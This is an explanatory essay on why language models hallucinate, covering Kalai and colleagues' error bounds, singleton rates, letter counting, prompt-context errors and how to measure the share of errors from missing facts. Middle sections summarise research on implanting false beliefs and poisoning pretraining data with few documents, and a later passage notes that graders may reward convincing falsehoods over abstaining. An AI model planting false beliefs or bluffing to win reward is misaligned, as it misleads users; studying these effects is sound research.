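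Letter counting is the more modern example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, and some of their answers were as high as 7. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly answered 1.

Counting letters is hard for these models partly because they read tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's models might receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have to know how each piece is spelled. Kalai and colleagues assume that V3 and R1 had similar training data and conclude that R1 is a better model for this task. A letter count can be worked out by a rule, so missing facts can't explain V3's mistake.

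A model can be too weak because its design can't represent the right rule, as with the trigram model, or because training failed to find a rule that the design could represent. The letter-counting example doesn't show which applies to V3. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, repeats the question with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered correctly without step-by-step reasoning, while the default DeepSeek model still answered 3 unless its reasoning mode was on. So reading tokens doesn't by itself prevent a model from counting letters, and V3's error may have come more from its training than from its design.

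Some questions are too hard for any practical model. Suppose a user asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message, and the training source always gives the right decryption. Without the key, no efficient method can tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance. If a model misjudges at least 49.5% of them, the bound implies an error rate of at least 99%, minus the miscalibration and a tiny ratio term.

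### Errors copied from the training data

The wider bound still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise the error rate, but they discuss this effect only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and don't analyse it mathematically. In their lecture notes, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo call hallucinations caused by mistakes in the data more predictable and therefore less interesting.

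Whether an error copied from the training data is a hallucination depends on the definition. The usual definition includes copied errors because they are plausible falsehoods. Some researchers instead define hallucinations as statements with no basis in the training data or the prompt, which excludes copied errors. This difference doesn't affect the theorems, because they assume error-free training data, in which a falsehood can't have a basis.

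The bound would explain little about popular misconceptions anyway. The last model in the table gives 20% of its probability to a single falsehood, yet the bound gives no minimum error rate for that model. Because the validity test picks false statements at random, this falsehood makes up only one in 2,000 test items, however often the model repeats it.

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, measures how often models repeat human misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans call these errors "imitative falsehoods", a term that Kalai and Vempala mention. Post-training has since made the problem less serious by reducing how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

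*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* puts the rate of errors in training data at 2% to 3%. If a base model repeated statements in proportion to how often it read them, about 2% to 3% of its statements would be copied errors. This is well below the 22% of AA-Omniscience questions that Claude Fable 5.1 answered wrongly, but not much below Gemini 4 Carbon's 5%. Greedy decoding should copy fewer errors, because it repeats a falsehood only if it is more common than the true version.

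Wrong answers in the training data are less likely to displace the right one when they differ from each other. Suppose half the documents that answer a question are right, and the other half are divided equally among five wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies, regardless of truth, gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%, so the right answer is the most likely. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that this spread of wrong answers skews experiments that compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time, and instead compares it with all the wrong answers together.

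Training also favours text that a model can predict, and random mistakes are hard to predict. In an experiment with models of about 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, correct answers received a share of the probability five points above a neutral baseline when the false answers were random. When the false answers followed a pattern the models could learn, that share fell to seven points below the baseline. Training is therefore more likely to leave a model with consistent false beliefs than with scattered mistakes.

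### How much false text does it take?

Several recent experiments have trained models further on invented documents to see how many documents it takes to change the models' answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts.

| Documents for each false fact | Share of false facts the model accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 28% |
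| 500 | 32% |

The last 400 documents added only four percentage points, so even hundreds of documents left the model rejecting most of the false facts.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts needed more. The variety of documents also mattered. With the same total amount of training, acceptance of one false fact was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents but only 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

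The proportion of false text in the training data also affects how often models answer falsely. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued to pretrain models on true and false versions of the same facts. When half or more of the versions were false, more than 55% of the models' answers changed from correct to false, while their overall performance changed little.

These document counts don't transfer directly to ordinary pretraining, where a false claim is mixed with trillions of tokens of other text, but they do suggest that a few mistakes in the data rarely change what a model has learned well. Obscure facts are probably more vulnerable. If the only page that gives someone's birthday has the wrong date, a model that learns the date from that page will be wrong.

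Deliberate attacks may also need less text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites earlier research in which surprisingly few documents were enough to plant unwanted behaviour in a model during pretraining, whatever the size of the model or its dataset. A false claim about a well-known fact may need more text because the dataset also contains many true statements about that fact, whereas it often contains nothing that conflicts with a planted behaviour.

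Testing a single fact can miss some of the damage from misleading training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of people arrested for arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer repeated the inflated number but still stated that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording had this effect even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Those models would have passed a test of the number alone.

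False text can also distort the singleton rate. Suppose 100 pages give Ana's correct birthday and one page gives a wrong date because of a typing error. The 2023 bound counts statements, so the wrong date is a singleton because it appears exactly once, even though Ana's birthday is well covered. Ana's birthday isn't a singleton in the 2025 bound, which counts questions, because the data contain 101 answers to the question of when she was born.

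### Errors about text in the prompt

When a user asks for a summary of a supplied document, the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember them. Models still sometimes contradict the document or add details it doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that models must make these errors. If the document and the answer are enough to reveal a mistake, a system can check each answer and discard the bad ones. They also note that OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reduced errors of this kind more than errors about the outside world.

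Checking summaries against their source documents need not conflict with calibration. Error-free training text contains no summaries that contradict their documents, so removing such summaries from a model's output makes it more like the training text. A system can't do the same with guesses about birthdays missing from the training data, because it can't identify the wrong ones.

A check only works if the checker can recognise the mistake. The 2025 paper treats miscounting the letters in "DEEPSEEK" as an error that contradicts the prompt, since the prompt contains the word. But a model too weak to count the letters may also be too weak to check the count, even though it has the information it needs.

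Hu and colleagues tested how well models respect what a prompt implies. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers had a GPT model write similar everyday scenarios, each with two options, one of them tempting but impossible. After filtering and some controlled changes, they had 500 questions.

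| Model family | Wrong choices out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 36.4% |

Missing facts can't explain these errors, since all of these models have read that cars go to car washes. The tenfold range also shows that the errors aren't inevitable in language models. But the questions were deliberately misleading, and choosing between two actions is a different task from summarising a report, so the table doesn't show how often models misrepresent documents. Models seem to use relevant text well when it is short and clear, as they did in the same researchers' test about similar scientists once the prompt included both profiles.

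As with the scientists, Hu and colleagues blame associations that are frequent in the training text. In their theory, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly:

(frequency of the misleading association ÷ frequency of the relevant one) × (how strongly each association leads to its own answer, as a ratio)

If training text linked short distances with walking 20 times as often as it linked car washes with driving, and both associations were equally strong, the model would favour walking by about 20 to 1. This assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how much weight the two associations get. The theory therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the decisive detail, but not why it uses that detail in some prompts and not in others.

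Supplying a document in the prompt also helps because the model no longer has to store the facts in its limited memory. The singleton bound leaves out this memory limit. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory can be confident in some falsehoods even after perfect training on perfect data.

Another proposed cause is that a model writes one token at a time, so it may begin a sentence that it can't finish truthfully and then build on the mistake. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may affect real models, whose computing power is limited. They reject it as a statistical cause because the penalty for a whole document is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, so a model that predicted every next token perfectly would produce whole documents in the right proportions. Accuracy falls slightly in longer biographies, but this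 doesn't settle whether mistakes build on each other in practice.

### Does the wider bound explain errors or restate them?

The wider bound can describe almost all of these errors as classification failures. If a model recommends walking to the car wash, it has given a high probability to an invalid reply. The bound can also describe the LessWrong post's example of a model that solves an equation and gets 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2, though the post's writer regards this as a mistake in logic and not a guess under uncertainty. It also covers errors from limited capacity and failed recall, including the cases in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) where a model gives meaningful probability to the right answer but still outputs a wrong one.

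One objection to a bound this broad is that it only restates the problem. The LessWrong poster, who had read only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, worried that the link between writing and classifying might be "the trivial one". Any model that gives probabilities to sentences becomes a classifier once someone picks a threshold, so it is unsurprising that its writing errors and classification errors are related.

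A serious problem with the lower bound is that its misclassification rate comes from the same probabilities that produce the errors. To measure that rate for a trained model, researchers would need a large set of statements known to be true or false. If they could label such a set, they could instead sample the model's own output and count the falsehoods, which would give the error rate itself rather than a lower bound on it.

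The bound is informative when there is an independent reason to expect a high misclassification rate. The table shows which causes supply one.

| Cause | Where a misclassification rate could come from |
|---|---|
| Missing arbitrary facts | Half the share of questions with missing answers, which singletons help to estimate |
| A trigram model's short view | Direct calculation, 50% in the example |
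| Secure encryption | The assumption that nobody can break it, which gives nearly 50% |
| Miscounted letters | Only from testing the model |
| Misread prompts and documents | Only from testing the model |
| False training data | Outside the theorem, which assumes error-free data |

Of the errors that users of current models are likely to meet, only those from missing facts give a figure that someone could estimate from the training text. Trigram models are obsolete, and few people ask for decryptions. In principle, a researcher could calculate the lowest misclassification rate that a given model design can reach, but nobody knows how to do this for a large transformer. Das and Srivastava avoid this problem by using the innovation rate, which depends only on the model and its training data, but their result covers only arbitrary facts.

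Post-training can also add errors. The LessWrong post suggests that the people or software grading replies don't have every fact, so they may reward a convincing falsehood over an honest "I don't know". In that case, the grader's classification errors contribute to hallucination as well as the model's.

The best defence of the bound, which Vempala gave in a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, is that it connects the reasons for hallucination to the reasons for misclassification, which researchers understand much better. For example, the VC dimension in learning theory is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A learner may need more examples to find the right rule when the family allows more labellings.

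The lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues use VC dimension to compare grammar with birthdays. Grammar has a compact description, so its VC dimension is low and a model can learn it from a manageable amount of text. Birthdays have no pattern, so their VC dimension grows with the number of people, and each date has to appear in the training data. This explains why language models rarely make grammatical mistakes but often generate false dates.

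Knowing the cause of an error also helps in choosing a remedy. Text that contains the missing birthdays would help with errors about birthdays but not with a trigram model's errors. Step-by-step reasoning solved the letter-counting problem, but it can't provide a stranger's date of birth, and neither remedy would enable a model to break a secure code.

The connection to learning theory is less useful for predicting how often a particular model will be wrong because, as the LessWrong post notes, classical results such as those about the VC dimension are notoriously hard to apply to modern machine learning. The causes of error also overlap. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort them into problems with data, training and use, but stress that they can compound one another, for example when incomplete data combine with an unstable way of choosing words. If a model has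 read a birthday twice, once with the wrong date, and then guesses because its training rewarded guessing, its error has at least three causes. The wider bound counts that error once and doesn't divide it among the causes.

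## Can the bound's share of errors be measured for a real model?

To measure what share of a model's errors concern missing facts, we need to know which facts its training text contained. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models because the companies keep the text secret. A few open models come with their full training text, so in principle we can check those.

### What a measurement needs

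The bound's share of errors is simplest to measure for one type of arbitrary fact with a fixed format, such as birthdays written as a day and a month, because Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Researchers also need a searchable copy of the training text, a base model trained only on that text, and an estimate of the model's miscalibration. They need to choose people for the questions in proportion to how often the text mentions them.

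The easiest way to get such questions is to set aside a random sample of documents before training. Suppose these contain 10,000 birthday statements, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training text. The missing mass is then about 20%, which we can estimate this way without counting singletons. We can then turn the same 10,000 statements into questions and measure the model's error rate on them. The share we want is the fraction of its wrong answers that concern the 2,000 missing birthdays.

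Singletons are useful when a model has already trained on all the available text. When researchers can set text aside, they can also test how well the singleton rate estimates missing mass in real writing. *Forking* (2026) ran a similar test on short sequences of tokens. It used a formula based on the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often the next token would be one that had never followed the sequence before. The predictions were slightly low, at 86% to 94% of the measured rates, though the results might differ for facts.

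### What researchers have counted so far

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used infini-gram, a search index that can count any exact string in a huge text collection, to count phrases in Dolma and in a smaller open collection, the Pile. The index distinguishes capital letters and types of apostrophe, so the counts had to combine several spellings of each phrase. Dolma only approximates the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so a fact missing from Dolma may still have been in that training text.

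Other researchers have compared such counts with models' answers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in six snapshots of an OLMo model saved during training, recall rose steadily with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares OLMo 2's answers with how often Dolma mentions the people and things involved. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models and their training corpus, in which every mention of a person or thing is marked.

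In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often particular names and scientific terms appear in OLMo 2's training text. They then used another language model to write multiple-choice questions from passages containing those names. The table shows how often post-trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes chose the right answer from four options.

| Subject of the question | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
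|---|---|---|---|
| Names that appear most often | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| Names that appear exactly once | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| News from after the model's release | 34% | 38% | 44% |

The largest model got 32% of the questions about once-mentioned names wrong. The singleton bound doesn't cover these errors, because the answers were in the training text. However, the text may mention the same person many times under another name, so a fact about a once-mentioned name may appear more than once.

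We also can't work out from the table what share of errors is caused by missing facts, because that depends on the mix of questions. If a test had equal numbers of all three kinds, the news questions would account for 59% of the largest model's errors. If 90% of the questions were about the most frequent names and 5% were of each of the other two kinds, the news questions would account for only 25%. Both figures are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues kept only news questions that all three models had repeatedly failed to answer without answer options.

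Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, came closer to the measurement we need. They trained eight small base models on English Wikipedia and published how often the facts in a test called BEAR appear there. The models had to choose between complete statements, such as statements that named different cities as the capital of Uganda. They chose correctly for 26% to 33% of the facts with fewer than 1,024 matches in the text, and for 79% to 89% of those with more.

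For their best model, Christoph and colleagues fitted the curve:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + number of matches)^0.12

This gives 12% for facts with no matches, 19% for one match and 49% for 100. The first figure is above zero because the model can make educated guesses and the search misses some mentions. The curve is too low for very common facts. It gives 62% at 1,000 matches, but the model was right on 85% of the facts with more matches than that.

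The two studies still lack several things that a measurement of the bound's share would need.

| | Ye and colleagues | Christoph and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Names | Sentences that name both parts of a fact |
| Models tested | Post-trained | Base |
| Questions in the same proportions as the training text | No | No |
| Miscalibration as the bound defines it | Not measured | Not measured |

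BEAR also includes facts that are not arbitrary in the theorem's sense, such as which company makes the Boeing 747. Anyone could use the published counts to find how many BEAR facts appear exactly once in the corpus, but calculating the singleton rate also requires counting all its other facts of the same type.

Nobody appears to have published a singleton rate for arbitrary facts in a real pretraining corpus. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of posts about lunches might be singletons is only an illustration, as is the later figure of 20% for birthdays. Miao and Kearns knew the singleton rates in their experiments because they built the training sets.

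### Why counting facts is harder than counting strings

The same fact can be worded in many ways. "Ana was born on 3 May", "Ana's birthday is May 3rd" and "Ana turned 40 yesterday", in an article dated 4 May, all give the same birthday. If a program treats each wording as a separate fact, it counts three singletons where there are none. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in another use of the Good–Turing estimate. Grouping items by wording counts paraphrases as separate items, which makes the estimate of unseen items too high.

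A program that searches for one particular wording may also count a fact as missing when the text states it in other words. Christoph and colleagues reduced this problem by including alternative names and ignoring capitalization. But they searched one sentence at a time, so they would miss "She was born on 3 May" if Ana's name was in the previous sentence.

Their method also counts some sentences that don't state the fact. A sentence about a lawsuit might mention both the Boeing 747 and Boeing without saying who makes the plane. Birthdays have a similar problem when two people share a name.

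These mistakes matter most for rare facts. Overlooking one of a fact's 1,000 mentions barely changes its count, but overlooking the only mention of a birthday makes it look absent, and overlooking one of two makes it look like a singleton. Researchers could have a language model read every passage that contains a name and a date, but they would also have to check that model for mistakes.

### Estimating miscalibration

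Kalai and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate miscalibration. An auditor samples replies from the training source and from the model, then compares the share of each sample to which the model assigns a probability above the bound's threshold. If the share is 81% for 10,000 replies from the source and 84% for 10,000 from the model, miscalibration is about three percentage points, give or take one.

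The sample from the source should be text that the model hasn't trained on. Suppose again that a model only repeats its training statements. All of those statements would be above the threshold, and so would everything the model generates. An auditor who used the training statements as the sample would estimate zero miscalibration, although the real figure is roughly the missing mass.

The same problem affects a substitute for miscalibration that Miao and Kearns propose for when the source's true probabilities are unknown. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the groups' shares of the training data and the total probabilities the model gives them. In the bound, they replace miscalibration with √(D/2) and subtract another sampling term, which is about 0.027 for 200 groups and 100,000 examples.

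D rose and fell with true miscalibration in the bigram experiments. But D is zero for a model that only repeats its training data, so with enough data and a high singleton rate, the new formula would give a positive lower bound on hallucination for that model, even though it never hallucinates. Measuring D on fresh text from the same source avoids this error.

The share is also hard to measure because the bound concerns the probability of a fact, while a language model assigns probabilities to strings. Calibration for individual words isn't enough. Kalai and Vempala point out that old trigram models were calibrated in this way and still produced mostly gibberish. To find the probability that a model will output the claim that Ana was born on 3 May, we would have to add up the probabilities of every wording of that claim, and nobody can list them all.

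Nakkiran and colleagues grouped 50 replies by meaning, which avoids this problem for common answers, but the bound's threshold for birthdays is one in 364. A date with that probability would usually not appear in 50 replies, so deciding whether a date's probability is above or below the threshold would take thousands of replies per question.

The calculation is much easier if every reply has to be a day and a month in the same style, because a program can then calculate the model's probability for each of the 365 dates directly. The result describes the model's behavior in that format, which may differ from its behavior in ordinary writing.

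### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose researchers have solved all these problems and ask a model 1,000 questions in the same proportions as in its training text. All the numbers here are invented. The model first answers every question. After further training, it says "I don't know" to four fifths of the questions it used to get wrong about missing facts.

| How often the training text gives the fact | Questions | Errors when it always answers | Errors after the further training |
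|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 190 | 38 |
| A few times | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Often | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 148 |

Missing facts account for 190 of the 300 errors (63%) at first and 38 of 148 (26%) afterwards. The share fell because the model abstained more. The training text hasn't changed and still lacks the same 200 facts.

The share also depends on how well the researchers searched the text. If a fifth of the facts they counted as missing were in the text but worded differently, and errors were spread evenly among the 200 questions, missing facts would account for 152 of the original 300 errors, or 51%.

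The share of errors that the theorem guarantees differs from all of these figures. The model guessed right on 10 of the 200 missing facts, as we would expect if each question had 20 equally likely answers. With 19 wrong answers per question, the 2025 bound subtracts 2/19, which lowers the floor from 20% to about 9.5% even with perfect calibration and unlimited data. The theorem would then guarantee 9.5 points of the 30% error rate, or about a third of the errors. After the further training, the extra abstentions would add about 0.15 to the model's miscalibration, which the bound also subtracts, so there would be no floor.

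Anyone who publishes the bound's share of errors therefore also has to report how readily the model abstains. A single instruction can change this, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues, and it can differ between models, as it does between OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

A model makes an error about a missing fact only if it lacks the fact and answers anyway, so removing either condition prevents the error.

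In the example, if the model had fully learned the 200 missing facts, it would have avoided 190 of its 300 errors, or 63%. If it had instead abstained on every question it was going to get wrong, it would have avoided all 300, or 100%. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to 163% because the 190 errors count towards both.

So missing facts can cause most of a model's hallucinations even if its willingness to guess causes all of them. Because the same error can have both causes, the 63% figure for missing facts doesn't imply that guessing causes only the other 37%.

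### Classifying errors and testing changes

One way to study the causes of errors is to classify them. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced false statements from several models to open collections of text and sorted them into three types. In Type A errors, the correct fact was in the training data. In Type B errors, the data contained the false statement or something that could be misread as supporting it. In Type C errors, the data contained neither. An error can be both A and B, for example if the data include both accurate articles and conspiracy theories about where Barack Obama was born.

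The results differed greatly between subjects. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the text searched often contained the right one. When they invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The names of 38% to 72% of the software packages that models invented appeared in the text, but some of these appearances referred to private code with the same name and were not false claims that a public package existed.

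OLMo was the only model in this work with publicly documented training data. For the others, the researchers searched collections that the models might have been trained on, so a fact's absence there is weak evidence that the training data lacked it.

Even a perfect search of the training data couldn't show that adding a missing fact would have prevented an error. The model might still have failed to learn it, as it does with many rare facts, or failed to recall it. Finding the correct fact in the data doesn't show that the model stored it either. *HALoGEN* leaves to future work how adding or removing particular training data would change the errors.

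Classifications based on a model's own answers have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues note that testing more rewordings can only reduce the number of errors for which the knowledge seems inaccessible, so their figure is an upper limit. Hu and colleagues also classified errors, and found that models often knew both of the facts they needed.

The alternative is to change one thing and see which errors disappear. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Letting the models think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. This shows how much one remedy helps, but another might recover facts that this one didn't.

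One way to test whether missing knowledge caused an error is to supply outside knowledge and see whether the error goes away. Kim and colleagues tried methods that supply such knowledge, and these corrected only about 20% of the detected errors that no rewording had fixed. Missing knowledge could still have caused some of the remaining errors, unless we know that the methods supplied the right facts.

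Changing the training data is a more direct test. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of singletons in their materials and DNA experiments, and Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without certain documents. Neither group also varied how readily the model abstained, so neither could measure how the effect of missing facts depends on abstention.

An experiment that varied both would need two base models, one trained with a chosen set of facts and one without. Each would then go through two kinds of post-training, one that rewards guessing and one that rewards abstention. The table continues the invented example for the 200 facts. It assumes that the added facts appear only a few times in the training text, so the model still gets 30% of them wrong when it guesses, and that training to abstain removes four fifths of the errors for both base models.

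| Errors on the 200 questions | Model trained to guess | Model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the training text | 190 | 38 |
| Facts added to the training text | 60 | 12 |

Adding the facts prevents 130 errors if the model guesses but only 26 if it abstains. Training the model to abstain prevents 152 errors if the facts are missing and 48 if they are present. Making both changes prevents 178. We could average the two possible orders and credit 78 of these to the added facts and 100 to abstention, but the average would not show that adding the facts prevents five times as many errors when the model guesses as when it abstains.
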